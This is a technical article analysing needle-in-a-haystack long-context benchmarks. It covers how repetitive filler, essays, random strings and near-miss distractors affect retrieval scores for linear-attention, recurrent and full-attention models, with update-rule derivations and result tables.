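| | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of input within the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
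| TTT-E2E, S-NIAH-1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Same window, no updates, S-NIAH-1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Full attention, S-NIAH-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TTT-E2E, S-NIAH-3 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Full attention, S-NIAH-3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

On S-NIAH-2, a number in essays, full attention scored 0.86 at 128,000 tokens and TTT-E2E 0.05.

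TTT-E2E's scores follow the first row closely. It apparently found the needles still within reach of its attention and almost none of the others, so its weight updates preserved practically nothing of the hidden numbers. Tandon and colleagues accept this, describing full attention's strength as nearly lossless recall and their own method as compression that leaves out details that seem irrelevant. Repetitive filler didn't prevent the loss, since a model with a small memory can pass with easy filler only if it has learned to keep the needle.

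The prediction results support the gist view less strongly than they first appear to. Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from the early part of the input, and it is present in the first 1,000 tokens, before TTT-E2E makes any update. Near the end of the input the two models are almost level. This suggests that the gist was about as useful as a complete record for predicting the next word of a book. A low average loss can also hide poor recall, because few tokens depend on recalling an earlier phrase, as Arora and colleagues found.

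### Strings that a model must return exactly

Those few tokens can be the ones a user needs. Code, logs and tables are full of strings that nobody could guess, such as commit hashes, serial numbers, invoice numbers and meter readings. An account number with one wrong digit is useless or belongs to someone else. On this view, random-string tests are a denser version of a task that is common in ordinary office work.

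The redundancy of real documents is uneven, so it doesn't help here. At the 0.2 bits per byte that Magic measured for private code, a file of 100,000 characters carries about 20,000 bits. A single 40-digit hexadecimal hash in that file carries 160 bits, which is 0.8% of the information in 0.04% of the characters. If the hash never appears again in the text, forgetting it doesn't raise the model's prediction loss, so training on prediction does little to train a model to retain it for a later question.

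S-NIAH-3 is the closest test to this situation in Tandon and colleagues' results, and full attention won by 0.64 to 0.03 at 128,000 tokens. But full attention also scored 0.64 at 8,000 tokens, where Gated DeltaNet reached 0.91. Copying a UUID seems hard for models of this size even in a short input, so the score depends on more than memory.

The other side can reply that exact strings are the easiest things to search for, so a system could keep the gist in the model and leave identifiers to a search tool. This works if the user has part of the string or a label that appears beside it, but not if the user asks which of last night's orders failed first, because that question contains no string or label to search for. A good test of this case would combine a question like NoLiMa's, which shares no words with the needle, with an answer that can't be guessed.

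### The plain test as a minimum check

People who keep the plain needle test defend it more modestly, as a minimum check. It takes little work to write, run and score, and any model that can use a long input ought to pass. Suppose that 99% of models with this ability pass, and so do 90% of models without it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by only 1.1, while a failure cuts them to a tenth.

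Kamradt's 2023 charts show a difference in how two models failed that a single average for each would have hidden. OpenAI had stressed GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on long inputs, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, Kamradt found that its recall declined above 73,000 tokens, with the misses between 7% and 50% of the way down the document. It always found a sentence at the very start. In *LLM Context Length Testing*, Claude 2.1's accuracy fell progressively as the input grew.

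Charts of depth against length can also expose faults in the test itself. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, from a public collection of tests on a UK government code site, reports results for two models from the French company Mistral. The medium-sized model did worse than the small one, and did especially badly when the needle was at the end of the input. Owen Parsons, who contributed this version, read the answers and found that many marked wrong were correct. One needle was a made-up fact about the first band to play on the Moon, and the grading model rejected the right answer because no band has played there. Each model graded its own answers, and the medium one more often marked correct answers wrong.

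So a failure on the plain test shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the grader or, as with Claude 2.1, in the prompt.

Finished models now rarely fail the plain test. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Brazilian models, says most current models score above 98%. It still considers the test useful for checking basic long-context function, but the Sabiá-4 developers have moved to a harder one in which the model must track several related items through a long conversation. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) shows near-perfect retrieval from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with a slight dip at the upper end, for a model that combines compressed summaries of earlier text with some full attention. Scores in the *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) are a little lower, between 88% and 94% at the longest inputs each model was tested on.

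A test that is saturated at one length can still be informative at longer ones, though. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, trained models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and found single-needle retrieval saturated within that length. They still ran the test at up to 32,000 tokens to see where retrieval failed after they stretched the models' position encodings. *SATFormer* (2026) reports a similar experiment with small models trained on 4,000 tokens. From 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer fell from 68.0% to 7.3%, while a variant called MUDDFormer fell from 88.7% to 65.3%. *SATFormer* presents this as a targeted stress test, not as evidence of general long-context ability. Even for that purpose, the results can be erratic. Another variant scored 13.3%, 0%, 33.3% and 5.3% at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, which would make it hard to infer a length limit.

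There is also a way to get more out of a test that every model passes. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99.9% will usually both be marked correct. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) therefore measures the perplexity of the correct answer:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of the answer's n tokens. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty. In a study of Hunyuan-A13B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, the usual score suffered from what the paper calls "deceptive saturation". Perplexity followed the model's progress during training more faithfully, and correlated better with its later results on other benchmarks.

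The case for keeping the plain test as a minimum check depends on people treating a pass as a minimum, and they often infer more from it. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* concludes from needle scores that its best model is suitable for legal document review and analysis of large codebases, although it concedes that the test is contrived. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that many papers cite near-perfect single-needle scores as evidence that linear-attention models can handle longer inputs. It calls such scores "genuine but misleading", because the needle is so easy to recognise.

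### Where the three views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what a test is for, and no experiment will settle that. Much of it, however, turns on matters of fact:

- **How much an easy haystack inflates scores.** Magic's argument assumes that fixed-memory models pass plain needle tests by storing almost nothing. Tandon and colleagues' models failed even with repetitive filler, so the shortcut may be open only to some designs or some kinds of training.
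- **What makes retrieval hard for a full-attention model.** If the amount of information is the problem, random strings should be the hardest input. NoLiMa and HaystackCraft point to near misses and a lack of shared words, in which case a list of random strings could be fairly easy.
- **Whether natural text hides the damage when developers shrink a model's cache.** Supporters of random strings expect it to, since a model can fill gaps in prose by guessing. Supporters of natural text may answer that damage of this kind doesn't matter if users never notice it.
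- **Why models fail on random strings.** A failure might reflect a lack of memory, but it could also come from a lack of practice at copying such strings, from the way the tokenizer splits them, or from the scoring.
- **Which scores predict results on real documents.** This depends partly on how often real work requires an exact string that nobody could guess. The plain test has the least to prove here, because its defenders need only show that models which fail it also do badly in practice.

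## How repetitive filler changes the scores of fixed-memory models

Whether a fixed-memory model can take the shortcut that Magic described depends partly on how it treats text it has already stored. Some models can process a repeated sentence with almost no effect on what they have stored, while in others each repetition weakens the stored needle.

The most direct way to measure the effect of repetitive filler is to compare a model's scores at the same context length on S-NIAH-1, which hides a number in filler, and S-NIAH-2, which hides a number in essays.

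### Writing the same pair twice

The simplest linear-attention model adds every new key-value pair to its state matrix S, even if S already holds that pair. DeltaNet, a later design, looks up the value S returns for the new key, then writes only the correction.

The rule comes from treating storage as a small regression problem. Take k and v as columns, so that Sk is the value the state returns for key k. The squared error for the new pair is ½‖Sk − v‖², and its gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. One step of size β against the gradient gives the delta rule:

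Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(v − Sₜ₋₁k)kᵀ.

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If k has length 1, multiplying both sides by k shows what the state returns after the write:

Sₜk = (1 − β)Sₜ₋₁k + βv.

Each write therefore shrinks the error for that key to 1 − β times its previous value. Once the error is zero, writing the pair again changes nothing.

Suppose S is a 2 × 2 matrix that starts at zero, β is 1, and the filler repeats a single pair with k = (1, 0) and v = (3, 1). The first write gives S = [3 0; 1 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. The state then returns (3, 1) for k, so the correction is zero at every later write and S stays the same. Under simple addition, S would be [3000 0; 1000 0] after a thousand writes. With β at 0.5, the state returns half the correct value after one write, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three, so each repetition still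 adds something, but less than the one before.

Adding a needle with key (0, 1) and value (5, 2) changes the state to [3 5; 1 2]. More filler affects only the first column, so the state still returns the needle's value however much filler follows. If the needle's key overlaps with the filler's, the next filler write changes the value returned for the needle, but later repeats don't. With the key (0.6, 0.8), for example, that value changes from (5, 2) to about (3.8, 1.5). Further repeats have no effect because the state already returns the right value for the filler.

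Real filler repeats more than one pair, but its five sentences have only 19 words and five full stops, or about 24 tokens. Each write changes S only along the direction of its own key k, because the correction multiplied by any x perpendicular to k is zero. Keys in these models often have 128 components, so 24 recurring keys leave most directions free. An essay of 4,000 tokens has far more distinct pairs than there are directions, so its keys must overlap, and each new pair disturbs what the state returns for earlier ones.

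### A memory that fades

Mamba2 handles old material by letting all of it fade:

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + vkᵀ, with α between 0 and 1.

A pair written n tokens ago keeps αⁿ of its original strength if α stays constant. At α = 0.999, a needle's strength falls to 37% after 1,000 tokens, 1.8% after 4,000 and 0.03% after 8,000, whether those tokens are filler or essay text. Repetitive filler, however, writes the same pairs again and again. If a pair recurs every 24 tokens, its copies build up to about 42 times the strength of a single write.

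The model computes a new α for each token, so depending on its training, it could learn to keep α very close to 1 while it reads filler. Fading also has the advantage of clearing out material that DeltaNet would keep until something overwrote it.

Gated DeltaNet combines the two mechanisms:

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

This update is the delta rule when α is 1, and it erases the memory when α is near 0. The memory still settles into a stable state under repeated filler, but the needle fades from it during the filler unless α stays close to 1.

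### Three designs in two haystacks

*Gated Delta Networks* compares these three designs in models of 1.3 billion parameters. All three were trained the same way, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of needles each model found.

| Model | Number in filler, 4,000 tokens | Number in filler, 8,000 tokens | Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | UUID in essays, 4,000 tokens |
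|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba2 | 65.4 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet loses 80 points at 4,000 tokens when essays replace the filler. In essays, it does no worse on UUIDs than on numbers, so the difficulty must come mainly from the haystack, not the length of the needle. In filler, it found nearly every needle even at twice its training length, so a test that used only filler would make its long-context memory look excellent.

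The models also rank differently in filler than in essays. DeltaNet is the best of the three in filler but the worst at finding a number in essays. It also scored below Mamba2 on six retrieval tasks with real text cut to 2,000 tokens, averaging 26.2% to Mamba2's 29.8%.

Mamba2 lost only nine points at 4,000 tokens when the haystack changed from filler to essays, as expected if its memory fades at a similar rate in both. *Gated Delta Networks* attributes Mamba2's low score in filler to overly fast decay, and DeltaNet's low score in essays to having no way to clear its memory. Gated DeltaNet did equally well in both haystacks at 4,000 tokens. At 8,000, however, it found 91.8% of the needles in filler but only 29.6% in essays, so its gate only delayed the failure in essays.

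Later designs show the same order of difficulty. *Memory Caching* (2026) lets recurrent models keep copies of earlier states, so their memory grows with the input. At 16,000 tokens, one variant scored 100% on S-NIAH-1, 83.0% on S-NIAH-2 and 28.6% on S-NIAH-3. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reports a much steeper fall across the three tests for a Gated DeltaNet model at only 1,000 tokens, from 99.6% to 38.4% to 0.4%. However, its version of S-NIAH-1 hides a word instead of a number, so the needle gets harder along with the haystack.

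### When the model fails beyond its training length

Huang (2024) made a similar comparison in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, using a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The needle in both haystacks was a number attached to a word, and Huang placed it at the start, middle or end.

| Input length | Essays: start, middle, end | Repeated sentences: start, middle, end |
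|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 86.0, 73.6, 82.0 | 77.6, 70.4, 55.2 |
| 2,048 | 45.6, 20.8, 65.2 | 82.0, 76.0, 66.8 |
| 4,096 | 0, 0, 0 | 80.4, 56.8, 65.6 |

At 4,096 tokens, scores were zero in essays but respectable in repetitive filler. Replacing the numbers with UUIDs barely changed the essay results at 2,048 tokens, and the score at 4,096 was still zero.

The score of zero for needles at the end suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. Those needles came just before the question, so even a model that forgets quickly should have found some of them. More likely, the model stopped working properly once an essay exceeded its training length, perhaps because its state drifted outside the range it reached in training. Repeated sentences would keep the state within that range. If so, repetition can hide a general breakdown at long lengths as well as a shortage of memory. Not every model breaks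 down this way, since the smaller Mamba2 model in *Gated Delta Networks* still found 17.0% of numbers in essays at twice its training length.

A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, scored zero at 4,096 tokens in both haystacks, so repetition did not help it. A hybrid of Mamba2 and attention layers averaged 38% in essays and 58% in repeated sentences over the three positions.

Mamba2 depends on repetitive filler at greater lengths, but in the shortest inputs it scored lower in filler than in essays. At 1,024 tokens, it averaged 68% in repeated sentences and 81% in essays, with the largest gap for needles at the end. Huang doesn't explain this. After so many identical sentences, the model may tend to continue the pattern instead of answering the question.

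### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In Gated DeltaNet, the single number β controls both how much of the old value the model erases and how much of the new value it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* separates the two. An erase gate b has one number for each component of the key, and a write gate w has one for each component of the value. If S̄ is the old state after fading, the update becomes

Sₜ = S̄ + (w⊙v − S̄(b⊙k))kᵀ,

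where ⊙ means multiplying component by component. Setting every entry of b and w to β brings back the single gate. Fading is also more selective, with a separate rate for each component of the key, a feature that Gated DeltaNet-2 shares with an earlier design called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Repeated filler can still settle, because the correction vanishes once the state returns what the write gate asks for.

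The comparison again uses models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000 tokens. It includes two versions of Mamba-3, the successor to Mamba2. The SISO version writes one pair per token, and the MIMO version writes four.

| Model | Filler, 4,000 | Filler, 8,000 | Essays, 4,000 | Essays, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 97.0 | 55.8 | 62.6 | 21.0 |
| Mamba-3 (SISO) | 63.4 | 27.8 | 59.4 | 25.2 |
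| Mamba-3 (MIMO) | 93.0 | 35.6 | 64.2 | 27.2 |
| KDA | 99.2 | 70.6 | 89.0 | 30.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 97.6 | 87.2 | 32.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 39.2 |

The new gates improve scores modestly in essays but not measurably in filler, where Gated DeltaNet already scored close to the maximum. At 8,000 tokens, the models find 28% to 98% of the needles in filler but only 21% to 39% in essays. KDA trails Gated DeltaNet by 27 points in filler and by a little over one in essays, so a large difference in filler can evidently correspond to a very small one in more varied text.

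The delta correction, which reads the memory before writing to it, also helps when the filler is essays rather than repeated text. When the researchers removed the correction and kept everything else as similar as possible, the score for retrieving a number from essays at 4,000 tokens fell from 93.0 to 85.4, and the score for retrieving a UUID from essays at 2,000 tokens fell from 89.8 to 72.1. DeltaNet's trouble with essays is therefore not evidence against the delta rule itself.

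The 2024 and 2026 results for the same designs also give a rough measure of how stable the scores are. Mamba2's score in filler at 4,000 tokens rose from 65.4 to 97.0, although the model size, training text and amount of training were nominally unchanged. Its score in essays rose only from 56.2 to 62.6. Small details of training seem to strongly affect how long a model can hold one item in filler, so the 2024 explanation that Mamba2's memory fades too fast was at best true of the particular model tested then. DeltaNet's 80-point gap is much larger than any of these changes, but differences in training could easily produce a gap of 20 or 30 points between two designs in filler.

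Repetition stopped helping when the researchers added attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet on its own found 97.6% of the needles in filler at 8,000 tokens, but only 22.4% with the added attention. The other hybrids scored between about 47% and 55% in filler at 4,000 tokens and between 22% and 28% at 8,000, close to the shares of the input that their windows covered (50% and 25%). Their scores in essays were similar. Tandon and colleagues' model, which also had a limited attention window, showed the same pattern. A model with exact access to recent text probably gains little in training from keeping exact details in its recurrent state. If so, Magic's shortcut works for only some fixed-memory models because the others haven't learned to store the needle, even though their memory could hold it.

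### A memory that stops changing

Extra filler provably makes no difference to one recent design, LEMA. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) replaces ordinary attention with a dictionary lookup. Each key and each query is a string of 64 plus or minus signs. A query retrieves the value of the most recent earlier token whose key matches exactly, or zeros if no key matches. The model therefore needs only the latest value for each key, and writing to an existing key replaces the old value. LEMA's memory isn't fixed in size, but it grows only when new keys appear.

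The proof depends on the model having no position encoding, so that a layer's result at any token depends only on its input and on what the dictionaries contain. Suppose the model reads the filler over and over:

1. The first layer receives the same tokens in every repetition, so it writes the same keys and values each time. By the end of the first repetition its dictionary has reached its final contents.
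2. From the second repetition on, the first layer's lookups also give the same results every time, so its output repeats exactly.
3. The second layer therefore receives identical input from the second repetition on, and its dictionary reaches its final contents by the end of that repetition.
4. The same argument applies to each further layer, one repetition later than the layer below.

The memory of a model with L layers therefore stops changing after at most L repetitions of the filler. The needle changes the memory, which then settles again within another L repetitions. Once there are at least L repetitions on each side of the needle, adding more filler doesn't change the model's answer.

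Brösamle checked this on trained models. The largest, with 834 million parameters and 24 layers, stopped changing after 21 repetitions before the needle and another 21 after it, or roughly 500 tokens on each side at about 24 tokens per repetition. For this model, a nominally 64,000-token test is therefore the same as a test of a little over 1,000 tokens with the needle in the middle.

After the filler input, the dictionaries held 27,557 entries in all, or about 48 for each of the model's 576 attention heads. On ordinary web text, the average head held about 1,750 entries after 16,000 tokens and about 18,000 after 256,000 tokens. An entire filler input can also be described in 75 bits, so such a test requires a model to store very little.

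The next table shows the share of needles found on S-NIAH-1, from 500 prompts at each length. LEMA was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The other two models received some additional training on sequences of 16,384 tokens.

| Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
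| Transformer | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |

LEMA's small decline is consistent with the proof. In a short input, a larger share of the needles are so close to one end that the dictionaries have not settled on both sides, and the model may do slightly better on those needles. Chance could also explain part of the decline.

LEMA's scores are about the same at every input length because of the filler, and the model only affects how high they are. Brösamle also trained smaller LEMA models with shorter keys, and one version found only 14% to 17% of the needles at every length. Without the proof, LEMA's steady scores would look like excellent generalisation to inputs 32 times the training length.

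On tasks with essays or many competing pairs, the 834-million-parameter LEMA model rarely answered, usually leaving a blank where the number should be. Gated DeltaNet also usually left a blank, but it answered more often than LEMA when the haystack was an essay. Brösamle therefore also measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer. By this measure, Gated DeltaNet did better in essays up to 4,000 tokens, and LEMA did better at 16,000. Gated DeltaNet did better at every length when the haystack consisted entirely of competing pairs.

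The filler explains only part of LEMA's lead at long distances, however. In ordinary web text, Brösamle examined rare two-token phrases that occur twice, 8,000 to 16,000 tokens apart. The first occurrence should make the phrase's second token easier to predict when the phrase recurs. It lowered LEMA's prediction loss by 2.1 nats and Gated DeltaNet's by 0.7. LEMA does recall more than Gated DeltaNet over long distances, as the needle test indicated, but the test's scores of 0.89 for LEMA and 0.10 for Gated DeltaNet at 64,000 tokens greatly exaggerate how useful that advantage would be.

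### When repetition makes the test harder

Scores on repetitive filler can also greatly understate a model's capacity. In the same table, Gated DeltaNet missed 90% of the needles at 64,000 tokens, although its state has ample room for one seven-digit number and the filler should take up little space. The update rule suggests that this happens because the needle fades a little with every token, while each repetition renews the filler.

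How quickly this happens varies between trained models. At 8,000 tokens of filler, Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8% in the 2024 comparison, 97.6% in the 2026 one and 61% in Brösamle's, which used a smaller model trained on less than a fifth as much text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that training for recall can also change a given design's needle scores.

Repetition can also do harm through the way a model stores its input. Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, designed a layer that takes all earlier pairs into account instead of correcting the state one pair at a time. At each step it looks for the matrix S that minimises

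λ‖S‖² + Σ ηᵢ‖Skᵢ − vᵢ‖².

The sum includes every pair so far, with weights η that are smaller for older pairs, and λ keeps the computation numerically stable. A pair that occurs a thousand times appears in the sum a thousand times, but under the delta rule, repeating a pair doesn't change the state once the state stores that pair correctly.

A simplified calculation that ignores fading shows how this can affect a needle. Suppose a single filler pair occurs 1,000 times and a needle with a perpendicular key occurs once. Peng and colleagues set λ to 0.02 times the overall size of the matrix Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, which here is about 1,000, so λ is about 20. The layer then returns the filler's value at 1,000/1,020, or 98%, of its strength and the needle's value at 1/21, or about 5%. With 5,000 repetitions, the needle drops to 1%. The real layer is more complicated, but the needle clearly gets weaker as the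 filler accumulates.

Peng and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with this layer and with several competing ones, then extended them all to 128,000 tokens. Their model scored at least 10% higher, in relative terms, than the other fixed-memory models on questions about long documents and on questions with retrieved passages. On RULER's synthetic recall tasks, it kept up with them only at 4,000 tokens and fell behind at longer lengths. They attribute part of this to S-NIAH-1, in which nearly every word can repeat more than 10,000 times while the answer appears once, which they note is unlike natural text. Without S-NIAH-1, their model was competitive on the remaining ten RULER tasks, and its average over all the long-context tests was higher than those of the other fixed-memory models.

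Peng and colleagues dropped the test after a poor result, which invites suspicion, but they published the averages with and without it, and the results on questions about documents support their reading. The weakness may still matter in practice. Server logs can contain thousands of nearly identical lines and one that reports a fault, and a memory that loses the exception among the repetition would be a poor choice for reading them. The weakness may also come partly from the design. A later version has a gate that lets the layer write less for some tokens, and it does consistently better on long inputs, with gains that increase with length. Peng and colleagues now recommend that version, though they don't report whether it fixes the weakness on S-NIAH-1.

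Repetitive filler can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is on other text. It made DeltaNet look far better than it was on essays and Gated KalmaNet look worse than it was on documents. A filler score is most useful alongside a score for the same needle in essays of the same length. If a model scores high in filler but low in essays, as DeltaNet did, it can hold an item for a long time, but not when other material competes with it. If both scores are low, as they were for Mamba2 at 8,000 tokens in 2024, the model is probably losing the needle for some reason other than a lack of memory space.

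## What makes retrieval hard for models that keep the whole input

A full-attention model stores every token, so if storage were the only obstacle to retrieval, it would find a needle in essays as easily as in repetitive filler and would have no special trouble with random strings.

### Transformers in filler, essays and lists of needles

Models that keep the whole input retrieve roughly as well from essays as from filler. Hsieh and colleagues ran RULER on 17 models in 2024, with 500 examples of each task at each length. At 32,000 tokens, 16 of the 17 found at least 93% of the hidden numbers in both kinds of text, and no model's two scores differed by more than seven points. By comparison, DeltaNet's score fell 80 points at only 4,000 tokens when essays replaced filler.

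The results are less consistent at 128,000 tokens. The table shows six of the models. The third column of scores averages all eight retrieval tasks, including those with several needles or inputs made up entirely of needles. The last column also includes the tasks on tracing variables, counting words and answering questions.

| Model | Number in filler | Number in essays | Eight retrieval tasks | All 13 tasks |
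|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Yi-34B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.8 | 99.6 | 78.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.6 | 56.4 | 48.0 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 88.0 | 73.8 | 51.3 | 46.1 |

A shortage of storage can't explain Qwen2's 40-point gap between filler and essays, even though the gap resembles DeltaNet's. Qwen2 was trained on inputs of 32,000 tokens and relied on an adjustment applied at the time of use to handle longer ones. It scored 99.8% in essays at 64,000 tokens, so the adjustment probably stopped working beyond that length. Filler doesn't always help a model past its range. Mixtral 8x22B, which has a window of 64,000 tokens, found 24% of the needles in essays at 128,000 tokens but none in filler.

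The drop on the harder tasks is much more general. Only about half of the 17 models averaged above 85.6% over all 13 tasks at 32,000 tokens, although their developers all advertised at least that length. (Hsieh and colleagues chose this bar because it was the score of Llama 2 7B, an older model, at 4,000 tokens.)

Researchers varied the retrieval tasks for Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI with a window of 200,000 tokens, to see what made retrieval hard. Yi found every number hidden in filler or essays in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. It did worse when the needle was something other than a word paired with a number, and worst with UUIDs, where it sometimes left off some of the 32 digits in inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. Adding distractors steadily lowered its scores. When the whole haystack consisted of other needles, it lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. It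 often returned a value near the right one, so it seems to have found roughly the right part of the list but not the exact key. However, 256,000 tokens is beyond Yi's advertised window, so the 40-point loss may overstate how much distractors hurt it at lengths it was built for.

### Two changes at once

It is tempting to conclude from Yi's results that incompressible input is hard for transformers. But a haystack of random pairs differs from repetitive filler in two ways: it contains far more information, and every item in it looks like the needle. A fair comparison would need all four combinations:

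| | Haystack unlike the needle | Haystack of needle-like items |
|---|---|---|
| Compressible | repetitive filler | pairs that follow a rule |
| Incompressible | random words or numbers | random pairs |

Test designers usually go straight from the top left to the bottom right. If a drop in scores follows, either change could be responsible.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports that errors rise with the number of key-value facts in a prompt when the questions share no words with the facts. It suggests that independent facts compete for limited working memory or attention. But each extra fact also adds information, a distractor and more length, so the result has several possible explanations.

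### How near matches take attention from the right entry

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect the distractors. To look something up, an attention head scores every entry in the cache against the current query and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the right entry scores s and the others score sⱼ, the share that goes to the right entry is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ)).

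Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, illustrate this with a score of 9 for the right passage, 8 for a near match and 1 for filler. With 100 filler passages, the right passage gets 1/(1 + 100e⁻⁸), or 97% of the attention. Each near match draws as much attention as e⁷, or about 1,100, filler passages. Replacing some of the filler with near matches therefore has a large effect:

| Near matches among the 100 other passages | Attention on the right passage |
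|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Most of the loss comes from the first few near matches, and Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores. They kept the input at a fixed length and varied the share of Wikipedia passages that were relevant to the question but didn't contain the answer. On one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B had suffered 58% of its total accuracy loss by the time these passages made up a tenth of the distracting text. If every passage did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. In most settings, the early drop appeared whether the rest of the text was repetitive filler or random Wikipedia passages. *UNREAL* reports that the difference in harm between retrieved and random passages grows with the number of passages.

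The same formula shows why a model can still find the right entry among many near matches. Suppose N wrong entries all score g less than the right one. The right entry then gets 1/(1 + Ne⁻ᵍ) of the attention, which is half when g = ln N. For 100 wrong entries g must be 4.6, and for the 15,000 pairs in a HashHop input of 100,000 tokens it must be 9.6, so 150 times as many wrong entries require only about twice the gap. The lookup-table solver for HashHop succeeded by making this gap very wide.

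In practice the scores of wrong entries vary, and the highest one interferes most with retrieval. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) show that if the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is typically near σ√(2 ln N), so the right entry's lead must grow at about that rate. The formula gives 3.0σ for 100 distractors and 4.4σ for 15,000. The scores they measured in two open models were not normally distributed, but in Llama 3 8B the average highest score was still within 7% of the formula's prediction for up to 100 distractors.

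### Random text that doesn't resemble the needle

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to varying entropy while keeping similarity low. The needle is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Liu surrounded it with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, keeping the input length and the needle's position the same. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 96% and 100% in all three conditions. Three of the other four small models Liu tested also lost almost nothing at shorter lengths. For these models, incompressible text that didn't resemble the needle did about as little harm as repeated filler.

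When Liu filled the same positions with other sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The test is flawed as evidence for the effect of distractors because Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51. A long input therefore contains many sentences that give the river a different code, about 50 on average at 32,000 tokens, and nothing in the text makes one code the right one. A model that divided its probability evenly among the codes would lose ln 2, or 0.69 nats, with one conflicting code and 1.79 nats with five. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 and 3.26 nats in these two cases at 2,048 tokens, so ambiguity could account for roughly half of the loss.

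An experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues has the same problem. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model, 50 distracting sentences, some of them identical to the needle except for the number. They interpret the steep fall in accuracy as interference. But it is about what blind guessing among the candidate numbers would produce:

| Sentences identical except for the number | Accuracy, 15 trials each | Expected from guessing |
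|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |

With distractors that had the same format but a different label, such as "backup code", the model made no mistakes.

Lists of random pairs don't have this flaw, because every key is different. The better comparison is therefore with distractors that share the needle's format but not its key. In Liu's inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy stayed at 97% or above when no other sentence mentioned the same noun as the needle. At 4,096 tokens and above, every input had at least one other sentence that mentioned that noun, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of format alone.

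Ghaffari and colleagues tested longer inputs of 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total. In one version, all the records followed a single template, such as "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", with a different fictional character in each. GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60 questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 32 of 36. Both answered every question correctly when the other records were about unrelated objects. Giving the characters the same surname made the names more alike but did not lower accuracy further. GPT-4.1 answered 59 of 60 correctly and Claude answered all 32. These figures are rough, because more than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons and the models may have known some of the answers from the novels. They still suggest that 299 distractors in the needle's format lower a good model's accuracy only a little if the key is clear.

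Near misses written in ordinary language seem to lower scores more. Chroma tested 18 models in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the distractors gave a professor's advice or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. The drop varied by distractor and grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. NoLiMa and HaystackCraft also found that near misses lower scores.

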